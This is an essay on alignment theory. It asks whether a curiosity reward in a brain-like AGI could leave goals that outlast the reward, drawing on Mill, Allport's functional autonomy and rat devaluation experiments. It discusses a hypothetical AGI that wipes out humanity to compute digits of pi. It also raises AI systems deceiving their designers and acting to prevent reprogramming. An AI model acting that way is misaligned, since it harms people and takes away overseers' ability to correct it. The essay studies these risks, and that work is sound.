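# When means become ends: what human motivation suggests about a curiosity reward in a brain-like AGI

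## The argument from human motives to a curious machine

People often come to want for its own sake something they first wanted for another reason. Someone might take a job to pay the rent and years later be willing to do the work for nothing, or save for a house and go on saving after buying it. A *means* is something an agent pursues only because it leads to something else it values, and an *end* is something the agent values for itself. Philosophers and psychologists have long discussed how means turn into ends, and the question now also comes up in AI safety, in connection with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do any intelligent thing that humans can do. Such a machine may need a built-in reward for curiosity in order to learn anything. The fear, which we call curiosity goal drift, is that it would end up valuing inquiry, or some subject it had inquired into, as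 an end that its designers never intended.

The miser is the classic human case. John Stuart Mill observed in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that money is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", because its only worth is in what it will buy. Yet the desire to possess money is often stronger than the desire to use it, and can keep growing as the desires it once helped satisfy fade. Mill explained this by association. Money has helped satisfy so many other desires that people come to desire it directly, and merely having it makes them happy.

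Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, imagines in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem* an AGI so curious about patterns in the digits of π that it wipes out humanity and covers the Earth with supercomputers to calculate more of them. He offers this in a parenthesis, as an illustration and not a forecast. The AGI in the story bears nobody any ill will. It kills people because they are in the way of building more computers, which it can always use because the digits never run out.

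Nothing in the miser's inborn makeup marks coins as good, so the attraction must come from experience. The π machine differs from the miser because its curiosity reward is still running, and calculating digits is just the sort of activity that triggers it. A true machine miser would keep calculating digits after its designers had switched the reward off. Whether such a machine could exist depends on whether a learned value can outlast the reward that created it.

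### Two subsystems

Byrnes's reasons for expecting a curiosity reward come from a theory of the brain, which he sets out in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, part of a series he first published in 2022 and revised in January 2026. He divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which learns from scratch, and a Steering Subsystem, which does not. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Early in life its outputs are random and useless (it might make the animal twitch), but with experience it gradually develops a model of the world and a stock of skills. The Steering Subsystem is essentially the hypothalamus and the brainstem, and the genome fixes most of what it does. It holds rules such as "when cold, get goosebumps". Some of these rules produce behaviour without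 any learning. For example, a mouse's brainstem apparently has a detector for expanding dark blobs overhead, which usually mean a bird, wired directly to the circuit for running away.

The Steering Subsystem also sends training signals to the Learning Subsystem, the most important of which is reward. Byrnes uses this to explain why squirrels and humans turn out so differently even though their cortexes run roughly similar learning algorithms. In an example he admits is oversimplified, a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts in autumn, while a human's rewards things such as high social status. Similarly, in software, the same learning algorithm becomes good at chess or Go depending on the rewards and data it receives.

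The Steering Subsystem has no access to the concepts people think with. Concepts such as debt, popularity and soy sauce are patterns that the Learning Subsystem builds up over a lifetime. The genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will store them, so it cannot attach an innate reward to them directly. The same is true of money and π. If a person or a brain-like machine finds either of them attractive, that attraction must have been learned from rewards for something simpler.

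An *innate reward*, also called a primary reward, is a built-in signal that marks an experience as good or bad before any learning. In a machine, programmers write the function that produces it. A *curiosity reward* is an innate reward for novelty, surprise or progress in understanding. The *value function* is the learned part of the agent that estimates how good a thought, plan or situation is. It starts random and becomes informative through credit assignment, the process that gives value to the concepts active when a reward arrives.

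A thought's *valence* is the degree to which it currently attracts or repels the agent. In *[Valence series] 1. Introduction*, Byrnes gives the example of the thought "I could open the window right now". If its valence is positive, the thought stays and the person gets up. If its valence is negative, the brain drops the thought and comes up with another. Innate circuitry can set valence directly, as when something hurts, but valence can also depend on expected results. The thought of walking to the shop attracts a hungry person because they expect to get candy there. Valence is also different from pleasure. Someone who is cold may find it a nuisance to climb the stairs for a sweater, but the thought of doing it still has positive valence.

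Thoughts of money have high valence for both a miser and a hungry shopper with an empty purse, so an observer can't tell from valence alone whether money is an end or a means. The observer would have to find out what happens to the attraction when money stops buying anything.

*The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, is sympathetic to the theory but calls it "far from validated in its details". In support, it cites a 2023 *Nature* paper by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if evolution had put its species-specific instructions there and left the cortex as a general learner. The main opposition comes from psychologists who hold that evolution built specialised modules into the cortex. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI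 Safety"*, Byrnes lists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker among those who would probably reject a cortex that learns from scratch for this reason. The argument about curiosity can hold even if a good deal of the anatomy is wrong, because it needs only some innate rewards and a learner that acquires values from them.

### Why include a curiosity reward, and why remove it

Byrnes sorts the drives that could go into a Steering Subsystem into three groups. The first contains drives that may be necessary for general intelligence. Curiosity is his leading candidate, although he puts a question mark after it. The second contains drives that ordinary people have but intelligence doesn't require, such as the instincts behind love, guilt and fairness. He points out that high-functioning sociopaths seem to lack some of these and can still carry out elaborate plans. The third contains drives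 that developers might invent, such as one to increase a company's bank balance. He expects developers by default to include the necessary drives, which may include curiosity, and the invented ones, but to leave out the social instincts because nobody yet knows exactly how those work.

The argument for including curiosity is that an agent needs it to start learning. An experienced agent can reason that information will be useful, but a newly initialised one knows nothing about the world or itself, so it has no grounds for that judgement and no plan that would lead to it. It needs a drive to explore before it can know why exploring is useful. Byrnes points to the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where points are so rare that an agent rewarded only with points has almost nothing to learn from. Researchers made progress when they added rewards for novelty. Animals face a similar problem. Asterisk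 notes that a reward for surviving or reproducing would come far too late to teach a young animal anything, so evolution supplied intermediate rewards, including rewards for play and exploration.

Curiosity alone would probably not be enough. Byrnes calls it "completely undirected" and says a machine with no other drive might spend eternity studying the shapes of clouds or running Rule 110 in its head (a simple rule for updating a row of cells, which generates endlessly intricate patterns), and never notice people or technology. He therefore expects designers to add a drive to attend to things like human speech, much as newborns seem to have a mechanism that draws their attention to faces. Fixating on clouds, Rule 110 or π ruins a training run in a weak system, and in a powerful one it could take up resources that people need.

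It is also difficult to specify what triggers a curiosity reward. Most rewards in machine learning depend on visible events, such as winning a game. Whether something is novel depends on what the agent already knows, so a curiosity reward has to take account of what goes on inside the agent. The designers can write down the rule for novelty but cannot easily list the subjects it will make attractive, because those depend on what the machine happens to come across and in what order.

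Byrnes thinks developers don't need to keep the curiosity reward and accept the distraction it causes. Suppose an AGI already knows a great deal about the world and is trying to invent a better solar cell. It will look for new information and follow up surprises because experience has taught it that these habits help with inventing things. Curiosity has become a learned strategy, so the innate reward is now superfluous. Byrnes even expects that removing it would eventually make the machine more capable. That seems plausible, because an innate reward for novelty would keep pulling the machine back to lines of inquiry it would otherwise drop once they stopped helping with solar cells.

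Byrnes therefore considers curiosity a less serious problem than other parts of alignment (giving an AGI the motivations its designers intended), for which he sees no plan at all. He does see a danger that programmers might leave the curiosity reward on too long. They may be able to find the right time to turn it off only by trial and error, on machines that could be trying to deceive them. Delay is dangerous because an agent with goals about the future has a reason to protect those goals. An AGI already committed to its π project could foresee that reprogramming would end the project, and act to prevent it.

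Byrnes worries that programmers might remove the curiosity reward too late, but the comparison with human motives raises the possibility that a machine would still value discovery for its own sake even if they removed the reward on time. The solar-cell example describes a machine that seeks information because information has been useful. A real machine with this history would also have been rewarded for discovery itself throughout its early training, and its value function would reflect both. Removing that reward would not by itself erase the value the machine had already learned to place on discovery.

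### The argument in five premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. In humans, means often become ends.
2. They do so because a learned value can outlast the reward or need that created it.
3. A brain-like AGI would learn its values in a similar way, and curiosity would be among its innate rewards.
4. So whatever curiosity had made attractive could remain a goal after the designers cut the reward.
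5. Goals of that kind could compete with the ends the designers intended.

The opening premise is the easiest to accept. Mill thought it true of power, fame and virtue as well as money, and most people could add an example of their own. His evidence, though, came from observing himself and others, which can show that people say they want money for itself and act as if they do, but not why.

Premise 2 gives the explanation, and the argument depends mostly on it. There are at least two rival explanations. One is habit, which Mill himself recognised when he wrote that "we may will from habit what we no longer desire for itself". An old man who still counts his coins each evening may be following a routine, which need not involve valuing anything. The other is that the reward never went away. Even when a person has plenty of money, it still brings security and impresses the neighbours. A human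 case therefore supports premise 2 only if the original reward has really gone and the person still cares. The psychologist Gordon Allport believed that such cases were common and called the motives in them functionally autonomous.

Byrnes's own account of learning also gives anyone who takes premise 3 from him some reason to doubt premise 2. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) describes a process that updates desires throughout life, in both directions. Someone who tries a new activity and enjoys it wants to do it again, and someone who becomes depressed and finds old pleasures unpleasant stops wanting them. If experience corrects learned values that readily, they should not last long without support, unless something slows or prevents the correction.

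Premise 3 depends on the kind of machine people build. Byrnes means a future system that learns continually from a reward function and plans with a model of the world. He considers today's large language models a different class of algorithm, because their abilities come mostly from imitating human text. According to Asterisk, his model of the brain has little bearing on AI safety if language models turn out to be sufficient. Even for a brain-like machine, "in a similar way" refers to the learning process, not the full set of rewards. The human miser also has innate drives towards company and approval, which may hold the love of money in check. Byrnes forecasts that the AGI would lack such drives by default.

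The step to premise 4 is an argument from analogy, so it shows only that such goals could survive, not how often they would or how strong they would be. Their strength matters a great deal for premise 5. An AGI with a weak leftover interest in number theory might waste some computing time, and its owners might never notice. Trouble on the scale of the π example requires a goal that outweighs the AGI's other goals and has no natural stopping point. More computers would always help the AGI pursue such a goal, as would staying switched on.

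### Three things "means" can mean

The argument has a flaw that is easy to miss, because the word "means" covers three different relations.

An agent uses money as a means in its own plans. A shopper wants coins because they buy bread, knows this, and would stop wanting them if bakers stopped accepting them.

A thing can also acquire value without serving any plan, just by being present when a reward or punishment arrives. In Byrnes's example, Tessa punches someone in the stomach, and the victim mistakes her for her identical twin, Jessa. From then on, the victim flinches at the sight of Jessa, who has acquired negative value because the victim blamed her for the punch. Superstitions about lucky objects work the same way, but with positive value.

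Other behaviors are means only from the standpoint of whatever built the agent. Play helps a young animal acquire skills it will need as an adult, which is presumably why evolution made play rewarding. But the animal plays because playing is rewarding, not to acquire those skills, so play is an end for it from the start.

Curiosity belongs with play. It is a means only for the designer, who wants a competent machine; the machine finds discovery rewarding from the start. An AGI that values discovery for its own sake has therefore not turned a means into an end, as the miser does when he comes to treasure something that was originally worthless to him. So premise 1 does not directly support the claim that the machine's love of inquiry would survive the loss of the reward. Mill drew a similar distinction when he allowed that power and fame, unlike money, have some immediate pleasure attached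 to them. Curiosity is like power and fame in this respect.

The comparison with money works better when applied to particular subjects. No innate reward singles out π, clouds, or a certain style of experiment. They would become attractive because they were present when the curiosity reward arrived, or because the machine had learned to use them as reliable sources of surprise. In the second case, the machine would be using them as tools, as the shopper uses coins. If people do turn such tools into ends, then a machine that learns as people do might keep a favourite subject even after losing the curiosity that the subject once satisfied.

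The solar-cell machine therefore seems less safe than Byrnes's example suggests. Once the innate reward is off, the machine still seeks information constantly and successfully as a means of carrying out its own plans, just as a future miser uses money. If long use is enough to turn a means into an end, this machine could come to value inquiry for its own sake even if it had never had a curiosity reward.

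## Functional autonomy: Allport's account of motives that outlive their origins

Allport, a Harvard psychologist best known for his work on personality, argued in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937) that adult motives are self-sustaining systems that grow out of earlier ones but are "functionally independent of them". He thought a motive might begin in an instinct, but more often began in some bodily tension of infancy. As the person grows up, the motive stops depending on its origin, just as a grown tree no longer depends on its seed, and "whatever bond remains, is historical, not functional".

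Suppose a woman took up chemistry to please her father. If the bond between her interest and his wishes is functional, her interest should fade when he stops caring. If the bond is historical, as Allport holds, his wishes explain why she became a chemist and not a lawyer, but they don't affect whether she goes to the laboratory tomorrow. Allport therefore predicts that the motive will remain when the original reward is taken away. This is premise 2 of the argument about curious machines, applied to people.

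Allport was arguing against William McDougall and Freud. McDougall, a psychologist, held that only a few inborn instincts, the same in everyone, can motivate people. On this view a collector of bric-a-brac, a kindly old philanthropist and a mother of several children all draw their energy from the parental instinct. Freud traced an enormous range of interests to the sexual instinct, and maintained that the structure of the Id, the instinctual part of the mind, never changes. Allport replied that the theorists couldn't agree on a list. One listed four wishes and another eighteen propensities, which suggested to him that human motives are too varied for any list. This argument is weak (early chemists disagreed about the elements too), so his case has to rest on examples.

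The idea of how a motive becomes independent of its origin came from Robert Woodworth, another American psychologist. Woodworth called any course of behaviour that brings about an adjustment a "mechanism", and the process that sets mechanisms going a "drive". A hungry man who learns to fish has to acquire a chain of mechanisms, such as finding bait, rowing and reading the water. At first he uses them only to get food. With practice, according to Woodworth, some of these mechanisms start to be activated directly and become drives themselves, so the man wants to go out on the water even when he isn't hungry.

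Another of Woodworth's ideas complicates this one. In *Dynamic Psychology* (1918) he argued that people are born with specific capacities as well as general instincts, and that such a gift amounts to "a specific interest and an ability to learn specific things". He saw no reason why instincts should drive behaviour and these capacities should not. If he was right, a man who seems to have acquired a love of music through years of forced practice may have been born ready to love it, and the practice only gave him the chance to find out.

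### Sailors, workmen and mothers

Allport begins with examples from everyday life. A man goes to sea to earn a living, later becomes a wealthy banker, and longs for the sea more each year he is away. A musician who first practised hard because somebody insulted his playing now loves his instrument more than anything else. A good workman can't bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when careful work earns no praise and costs him money. A young woman who never wanted her baby looks after it for fear of the neighbours and the law, comes to love it, and decades later stands by her grown child, now a criminal who drains her savings.

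These stories are believable, but Allport supplies the histories himself, saying that the sailor "may have" first loved the sea for his wages. Even if the histories are true, the examples show less than he wants, because he takes away one reward and leaves the others in place. The sailor no longer needs the wages, but a life at sea also offers company, adventure and open air. People don't have to learn to enjoy these things, and a man who liked them would miss them in a bank. McDougall has an easy answer to the example of the mother, too. In his terms, her parental instinct was slow to appear, and looking after the baby brought it out. Her fear of the neighbours would have kept her near the child long enough for this to happen, without itself turning into love.

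The workman is the best of these cases. He keeps to his high standards day after day without external reward, and they lose him money, so money can't be his motive. One can still say that he works for pride or for the good opinion of other craftsmen, and a defender of innate rewards would add that pride depends on an inborn need for approval. But this defender then has to find a hidden reward for every careful job the man does alone, and it is fair to ask for evidence of it.

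### Rats, phobias and unfinished tasks

The animal experiments come closer to a proper test, because the experimenter knows how the behaviour began. Allport cites a 1917 study by J. D. Dodgson in which rats that would learn a behaviour only when hungry often kept performing it after they had eaten their fill. This is a rough version of the devaluation test, in which the experimenter makes the original reward worthless and sees whether the animal still works. Later researchers controlled this test much more carefully. Dodgson's experiment leaves open whether the rats wanted something from the behaviour or were acting out of habit, which was one of the two rival explanations that premise 2 had to rule out.

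Another study on his list, by H. C. Gilhousen, is weaker evidence. Rats that had learned a long, difficult path to a goal kept using it for a time after they had learned a short, easy one. The long path still led to the goal, so the original reward had never gone away, and the study shows only that rats can be slow to change their route.

Willard Olson put collodion, a sticky solution that dries to a film, on rats' ears, and the animals scratched and cleaned them. He applied it again four days later. From then on, these rats made significantly more cleaning movements than untreated ones. A month after the start, a microscope showed no trace of irritation, but they were still scratching a great deal. So the behaviour did outlive its cause, at least for a few weeks. Allport concedes that the experiment doesn't show whether the habit was permanent. It also doesn't show whether the rats had come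 to value scratching, which a motive would require.

The biological rhythms Allport cites have even less to do with motives. A mollusc that burrows and resurfaces with the tide keeps doing so in a laboratory without tides, but apparently only for several days. This looks like the effect of a body clock.

A single accident or battle can leave someone with a phobia for life, although Allport knew that an ordinary conditioned reflex dies out, as when a dog stops salivating at a bell because food never follows. He adds a finding by C. E. Smith that a conditioned fear is harder to remove after twenty-four hours than straight away, and endorses the advice that drivers who have had a crash should drive again at once, before the fear takes hold. A simpler explanation is that people who are afraid of driving stop driving, so they never have the uneventful journeys that would teach them it is usually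 safe. The advice to drivers fits this explanation equally well.

The same goes for William Ellery Leonard, who wrote a memoir about his terror of locomotives. He traced the fear to a fright in early life, which explained why he had been afraid then but not why he still was. Allport thought this showed that the origin no longer sustained the fear. That may be true, but it doesn't follow that the fear sustained itself, because knowing where a fear of trains came from doesn't give someone the experience of repeatedly standing near them unharmed.

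Experiments on unfinished tasks have the advantage that their subjects are people who seem to want something. Bluma Zeigarnik reported in 1927 that people remember interrupted tasks better than completed ones. Maria Ovsiankina reported in 1928 that people she interrupted in a task would return to it even against considerable opposition. Isabelle Kendig found that even trivial tasks, begun casually, could become almost haunting until people finished them. Allport concludes that completing the task has become a "quasi-need" with a force of its own, and that rivalry and self-assertion aren't needed to explain it.

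This is good evidence that a task can start to motivate someone within minutes, but poor evidence that the motivation outlasts its origin. The subjects had agreed to do what an experimenter asked, and as far as anyone knows they still wanted to oblige when they resumed the task. The motivation also disappears once the task is complete, so a lasting passion would have to work differently or be directed at a task that nobody can complete.

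### The student and Pasteur

The two examples closest to curiosity are about study. In one, a student takes a course because the college requires it, because it pleases his parents, or because the class meets at a convenient hour. He ends up absorbed in the subject, perhaps for life, and is unhappy without it. Allport writes that "the original motives are entirely lost," which is surely true of the convenient hour. Most readers will know someone whose career began this way.

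Allport's other example is Louis Pasteur, who for long periods was oblivious to health, food, sleep and family, "losing himself in the white heat of research". Allport argues that concern for any of these things could not have been the root of Pasteur's devotion to his work. In his account, the skill itself had come to motivate Pasteur, and "no primitive motivation is needed" to explain his devotion.

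Curiosity is not on the list of things that Pasteur neglected. If people have an innate curiosity reward, a working scientist receives it constantly, which would explain Pasteur's devotion. The student would simply have moved from one reward to another. He took the class for his parents' sake, found the subject interesting, and has been rewarded by his curiosity ever since. The reward that created his attachment to the subject would still be maintaining it, so his motive would not have become autonomous.

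Allport could avoid this problem because he doubted that curiosity was innate. He lists it with maternal conduct, gregariousness and workmanship as alleged instincts that might be acquired. If these are not instincts, he says, they must be "autonomous sentiments" with just as much force. His use of Pasteur depends on this doubt. The argument about a brain-like AGI, by contrast, assumes a curiosity reward from the start. Anyone who accepts that assumption can't cite Pasteur as proof that the love of inquiry survives without the reward, because Pasteur would have had the reward all his life.

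This objection is weaker against attachment to one particular subject. Many fields could have satisfied the student's curiosity, yet he is unhappy without this one. To test whether the attachment is more than a habit of going where he has found interesting things before, one would have to make his subject boring and see whether he stayed.

### Why perfected habits do not become drives

McDougall made the best-known objection to Woodworth's idea in *Motives in the Light of Recent Discussion* (1920). If use can turn a mechanism into a drive, the most practised mechanisms should have the most driving force. Adults have walked, spoken and dressed many thousands of times, yet they don't generally feel an urge to button a shirt. They dress to go out, and walk to get somewhere.

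Allport thought this serious enough to change the theory. He now says that neither a perfected skill nor an automatic habit has driving power, and that "the imperfect talent and the habit-in-the-making" are what drive people. A small child learning to walk does it for its own sake. Someone learning to drive has an unmistakable impulse to master it, but once driving is automatic, the impulse goes and the car becomes a way of getting to work. (In a footnote he allows for exceptions, such as people who like going for walks.) He holds that a motive is always a striving towards completion, so it subsides on reaching its goal.

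Allport argues that permanent interests last because nobody can complete them. When a man wants to acquire learning or perfect his craft, "his problems are never completely solved, his skill is never perfect". Allport counts science among these interests, along with art, religion and love.

If he is right, inquiry is especially likely to become a lasting end. Each answer raises further questions, so the desire to know would not subside as the learner-driver's does. This gives reason to doubt that a machine's interest in a subject would fade on its own.

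Allport's rule is harder to apply to the π-calculating machine than it looks. A machine with a good algorithm for the digits of π has a perfected skill, so by this rule, running the algorithm should attract it no more than walking attracts an adult. But the machine will never reach the last digit. Misers are in a similar position, because counting coins takes no talent but the hoard could always be bigger. "Unfinished" can describe a skill that could improve or a quantity that could grow, and Allport's examples of scholars and craftsmen are about improvement. They give some reason to expect an endless fascination with hard problems, but little reason to expect an endless appetite for digits.

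The reply to McDougall also weakens some of Allport's own evidence. Dodgson's rats had already learned their habit when they performed it on a full stomach, and a rat doesn't get better at scratching its ear. If only habits in the making have driving power, these animals weren't showing autonomous motives. Being unfinished also isn't enough to create a motive, since every university subject is unfinished and most students drop most of them after the exam without regret.

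An innate curiosity reward would also produce much the same pattern. A skill would be rewarding only while there was something left to learn, so toddlers would love walking but adults wouldn't notice it. Scientists would stay interested as long as their field kept surprising them. To distinguish this explanation from Allport's, one would have to switch off the curiosity reward and see whether the interest survived, which wasn't possible with Pasteur.

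### Slow extinction

Another criticism accepts that the original reward has gone but denies that the motive is permanent. Psychologists call the fading of a learned response when the reward no longer follows *extinction*, and it can take a long time. David McClelland stated this criticism in the title of a 1942 paper, *Functional Autonomy of Motives as an Extinction Phenomenon*. On this view, an "autonomous" motive is a learned one that hasn't finished fading.

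Most of the animal evidence is consistent with this. Gilhousen's rats kept to the long path "for a time", the mollusc kept its rhythm for several days, and Olson's last reported observation came after a month. None of these results rules out a gradual decline to nothing.

The everyday cases, if accurate, would be much harder to explain in this way. Allport says that the banker's longing for the sea grows over the years, and that the miser's thrift gets stronger after he has escaped the poverty that taught it to him. Extinction predicts a decline, so a motive that grew after its reward had stopped would refute the charge. But these cases are anecdotes, and nobody measured the strength of the motives over time.

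Another problem with the banker example is that he never tests his longing. A dog's response to the bell fades because it keeps hearing the bell and getting no food, but a man who sits in an office thinking about the sea has no comparable experience. His longing could therefore last for decades, much as the crash victim's fear lasts if he never drives. The workman tests his motive every day by doing careful work that nobody rewards. He is a better guide to a machine that goes on studying after its designers have switched off its curiosity reward, because each unrewarded discovery would be a chance for the learned value to fade.

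Slow extinction would still leave a safety worry, because a goal that took years to fade could do plenty of harm while it lasted. The designers would need to know how fast the goal fades rather than whether it fades.

### Allport's revisions

The longest-running dispute over the theory began in 1940, when the philosopher Peter Bertocci criticised it in the *Psychological Review* and Allport replied in the same issue. *The Role of Self-Experience in Personality Theory* (Connelly, 1973) traces the debate, which the two men continued as friends until Allport died in 1967. Bertocci mainly asked how Allport could account for the unity and continuity of a person whose motives keep becoming independent of earlier ones. If only history connects an adult's motives to the child's, it isn't obvious what makes them the motives of the same person.

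Part of Allport's reply concerned the burden of proof. He thought it more reasonable to take a motive "at its face value" unless somebody could show that an instinct or an infantile fixation was sustaining it, and he added that people rarely could. This is a sensible rule for talking to people. When the young Allport visited Freud in Vienna and told him about a little boy on the tram with a horror of dirt, Freud asked whether the boy was Allport himself, an embarrassing guess that the rule would have prevented. But the rule settles very little here, because the chemist can sincerely report that she loves chemistry for its own sake, and may be right, without having any idea what would happen to that love if chemistry stopped being interesting.

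In *Pattern and Growth in Personality* (1961), Allport divided functional autonomy into two kinds. *Perseverative* autonomy covers routines, addictions and the case of the rats. In each, a mechanism that one motive started "continues at least for a time to 'feed' itself", as Connelly quotes him. Höger (2012), in *Gordon W. Allport*, gives the example of children who brush their teeth because their parents make them, and eventually feel driven to repeat the routine. *Propriate* autonomy, from Allport's word *proprium* for the self, covers interests and values that a person regards as central to who they are. Höger takes from Allport the example of a son who takes over his father's firm without enthusiasm, grows into the job, and eventually makes it a large part of his life. Boeree's example, in *Gordon Allport*, is a person whose parents punished selfishness and who is now generous on principle.

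The split removes the conflict between the rats and the reply to McDougall, since a routine can now continue without being a passion. But with it Allport also concedes much of the charge of slow extinction. "At least for a time" is what McClelland's side would expect, and an outline published by McGraw Hill defines perseverative autonomy as the tendency of certain basic behaviours to continue without reinforcement. The bolder claim depends on the propriate kind, for which Allport had no experiments that removed the original reward. He did have studies in which people with strong artistic interests responded faster to words about art and remembered more items about it from a newspaper. These show that an interest steers attention. Such an interest might well last a lifetime because it keeps directing people towards things they enjoy, but it would then still depend on reward.

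Allport also listed motives that are not autonomous, including biological drives, fixations, sublimations and some neuroses, although in 1937 he had used neuroses as evidence for the theory. According to Connelly, he admitted that there was no simple test for whether a motive belonged on the list, and that autonomy came in degrees. His working criterion was that a motive is autonomous to the extent that it seeks new goals. Tarabay and Teunisse (2020), in an encyclopedia entry, quote the formal version, which requires the "tensions" in the new motive to differ in kind from those it grew out of. Neither version settles whether a motive is autonomous, because an old need can take up new goals, as when a man who craved his father's approval later craves a Nobel Prize.

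Allport named functional autonomy but did not explain it. His attempt at an explanation was to call it "the essence or core of the purposive nature of man", which doesn't tell us why one student comes to love chemistry and another does not. He acknowledged that nobody would understand the phenomenon clearly until they knew more about the neurological mechanisms behind it. The name was still useful because it distinguished a motive's origin from what keeps it going, and Freud and McDougall had tended to explain both at once.

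Höger, writing as a sympathetic psychotherapist, reports that specialists still know Allport for this theory, but that current personality psychology has not really taken it up. He also considers the talk of "energies" and "tensions" behind motives out of date. He prefers to define a motive as a goal on which an organism spends its general supply of energy. The behaviour stops when the organism reaches the goal, whether or not some special store of energy has run out. He thinks Allport would very probably have agreed. The point about inquiry still holds under this definition, since an organism pursuing a goal it cannot reach never gets to the point where it would stop. The definition leaves open how a learner acquires that goal, and whether it would keep the goal once pursuing it no longer brought any reward.

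## Conditioned reinforcement: when a signal for reward becomes a reward

Psychologists have studied a simple process in rats and pigeons that may supply part of the explanation Allport lacked. A *conditioned reinforcer*, or secondary reinforcer, is a once neutral stimulus that rewards behaviour because the animal has experienced it together with a reward. In the laboratory it is usually a light or a tone.

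*On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) describes the standard experiment. An experimenter repeatedly shows a rat a light and then gives it food, whatever the rat does, until the light alone makes it salivate. The rat then gets a lever that turns on the light but delivers no food, and it presses the lever over and over. Habit can't explain this, because the rat has never earned food by pressing the lever.

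The rat may still be pressing because it expects the light to bring food, as it always has, which would make the light only a means. Rigoli distinguishes means from ends by dividing the knowledge behind a decision into two parts. The *transition function* contains beliefs about what leads to what, such as that opening the fridge yields a chocolate bar nine times out of ten. The *reward function* gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is, perhaps 10 for the chocolate and 0 for the fridge. An outcome with a value of 0 can be a means but not an end. The standard experiment can't show whether the light's own value has risen above 0 or the rat has only learned that the light leads to food.

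Rigoli's "reward function" covers everything an animal values when it makes a decision, including things it has learned to value. The innate reward that programmers would write for a brain-like AGI is different, because the machine's learning would not change it.

### Making the food worthless

A devaluation test can distinguish the two possibilities, and J. A. Parkinson and colleagues ran one in 2005. Their rats first saw a visual cue followed by sugar water. The experimenters then gave the rats the sugar together with lithium chloride, which makes them sick and so puts them off the sugar. Finally, the rats could press a lever to see the cue. A rat that wanted the cue only for the sugar would have had no reason to press, but the rats still pressed. Rigoli takes this as proof that the cue had become valuable in itself, and therefore that learning can add new ends to the reward function.

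Sickness is a better test than a full stomach. In a 1992 experiment that Rigoli recounts, Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food, fed some of them, and then let them all press without getting food. The full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones. When pressing delivered food again, though, the full rats stopped after a few trials. They had only eaten this food when hungry, so they had to try it when full to learn that they no longer wanted it. This may also be why Dodgson's rats went on performing a learned behaviour after eating their fill.

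Burke, Franz and colleagues (2007) repeated the devaluation test in *Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations*. Over two to three weeks, eleven rats learned that a 30-second cue came with three flavoured sugar pellets. The team then split the rats into two groups that had responded equally well to the cue. Rats in one group were given the pellets for ten minutes and then immediately injected with lithium chloride, which made them sick. After two or three of these sessions, they refused to eat the pellets. The other group had the same injections but ate their pellets on different days, so they felt just as sick but had no reason to blame the food.

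For the test, the experimenters removed the food cup and gave each rat two new levers or chains. One produced the food cue for a second, on average every other time the rat used it, and the other produced a control cue. Over three half-hour sessions, the rats worked more for the food cue (p = 0.043). Whether the pellets had made them sick had no significant effect (p > 0.6).

The experiment used only eleven rats, so it could easily have missed a moderate loss of value. A second experiment in the same paper gives some reassurance. It used 24 rats, half of them with intact brains. The intact rats' preference for the food cue grew over the three days, again with no detectable effect of devaluation.

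The other half of the rats had damage to the basolateral amygdala, a region that helps animals learn what a cue is worth. They learned to respond to the cue as a signal for food as well as the others did, but they showed no preference for working to see it. Apparently a rat can treat a cue as a sign of food without finding the cue rewarding. The evidence isn't decisive, because the same damage also stops animals from adjusting when the food loses its value. These rats may have gone to the food cup without much idea of what the food was worth.

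### General value and specific value

A cue could be worth working for because it brings to mind a particular food, or because it has become attractive in a general way that isn't tied to any one food. Burke and colleagues used a procedure called transreinforcer blocking to create a cue with only the food-specific kind of value.

Suppose a rat likes banana and grape pellets equally, and learns that banana pellets follow light A and grape pellets follow light B. The experimenter then adds sound X to light A and sound Y to light B, and gives banana pellets after both. The rat learns nothing from X, because it already expects banana pellets after A. After B, it expects equally good pellets that taste of grape. Only the banana flavour is unexpected, so the rat associates Y with that flavour and nothing else.

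The five rats trained this way worked as hard for Y as for a normal food cue, and significantly more than for X. So a cue can reward behaviour just by bringing a specific food to mind. In the team's 2008 follow-up, devaluing the food made rats stop working entirely for this kind of cue. Rats with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, another region involved in reward, also stopped working for it, but worked normally for an ordinary cue. Burke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of value depend partly on different brain circuits.

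So general value survives devaluation. An ordinary cue has both kinds, which is why rats in the main experiment kept pressing for it after the food had made them sick. Likewise, if the π machine has only learned that digits of π lead to surprises, it should lose interest as soon as surprises stop being rewarding. But if π has acquired general value of its own, that value would remain, at least at first, after the curiosity reward was switched off.

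### Chains of cues

A cue that has become rewarding might pass its value on to another cue. In an experiment that Robert Rescorla published in 1980, animals first learned that a light came before food. They then learned, without being given food, that a tone came before the light, and they began responding to the tone as well. After Rescorla devalued the food, the animals stopped responding to the light but kept responding to the tone, even though the tone had acquired its value through the light.

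Rigoli concludes that the further a cue is from the original reward, the less its value depends on that reward. The light was partly a means to food and partly an end, while the tone, which had never come just before food, was only an end. Experiments in which rats learned to fear one cue paired with an electric shock, and then a second cue paired with the first, fit this pattern. The rats still feared the second cue after the experimenters had extinguished their fear of the first.

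These experiments measured how animals reacted to the cue, not whether they would work to get it. Rigoli acknowledges that nobody has yet combined a second-order cue, a devalued food and a lever. Rescorla's animals stopped reacting to the light after devaluation, whereas the rats in Parkinson's study still worked for their cue. Reacting to a cue and working for it evidently don't always go together, so an animal that salivates at the tone wouldn't necessarily press a lever to hear it.

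Value is also likely to weaken along a chain, for two reasons. Cues are worth less when the reward comes later, and each extra link adds delay. Training the second link also tends to undo the first, because each time the light follows the tone without food, the animal can learn that the light no longer brings food. A distant cue may therefore be more independent of the original reward but less attractive. In Byrnes's story, the supercomputers are one link further from the curiosity reward than the digits they calculate, so by this reasoning the machine might still want computers after it had stopped caring about surprises, but perhaps not very much.

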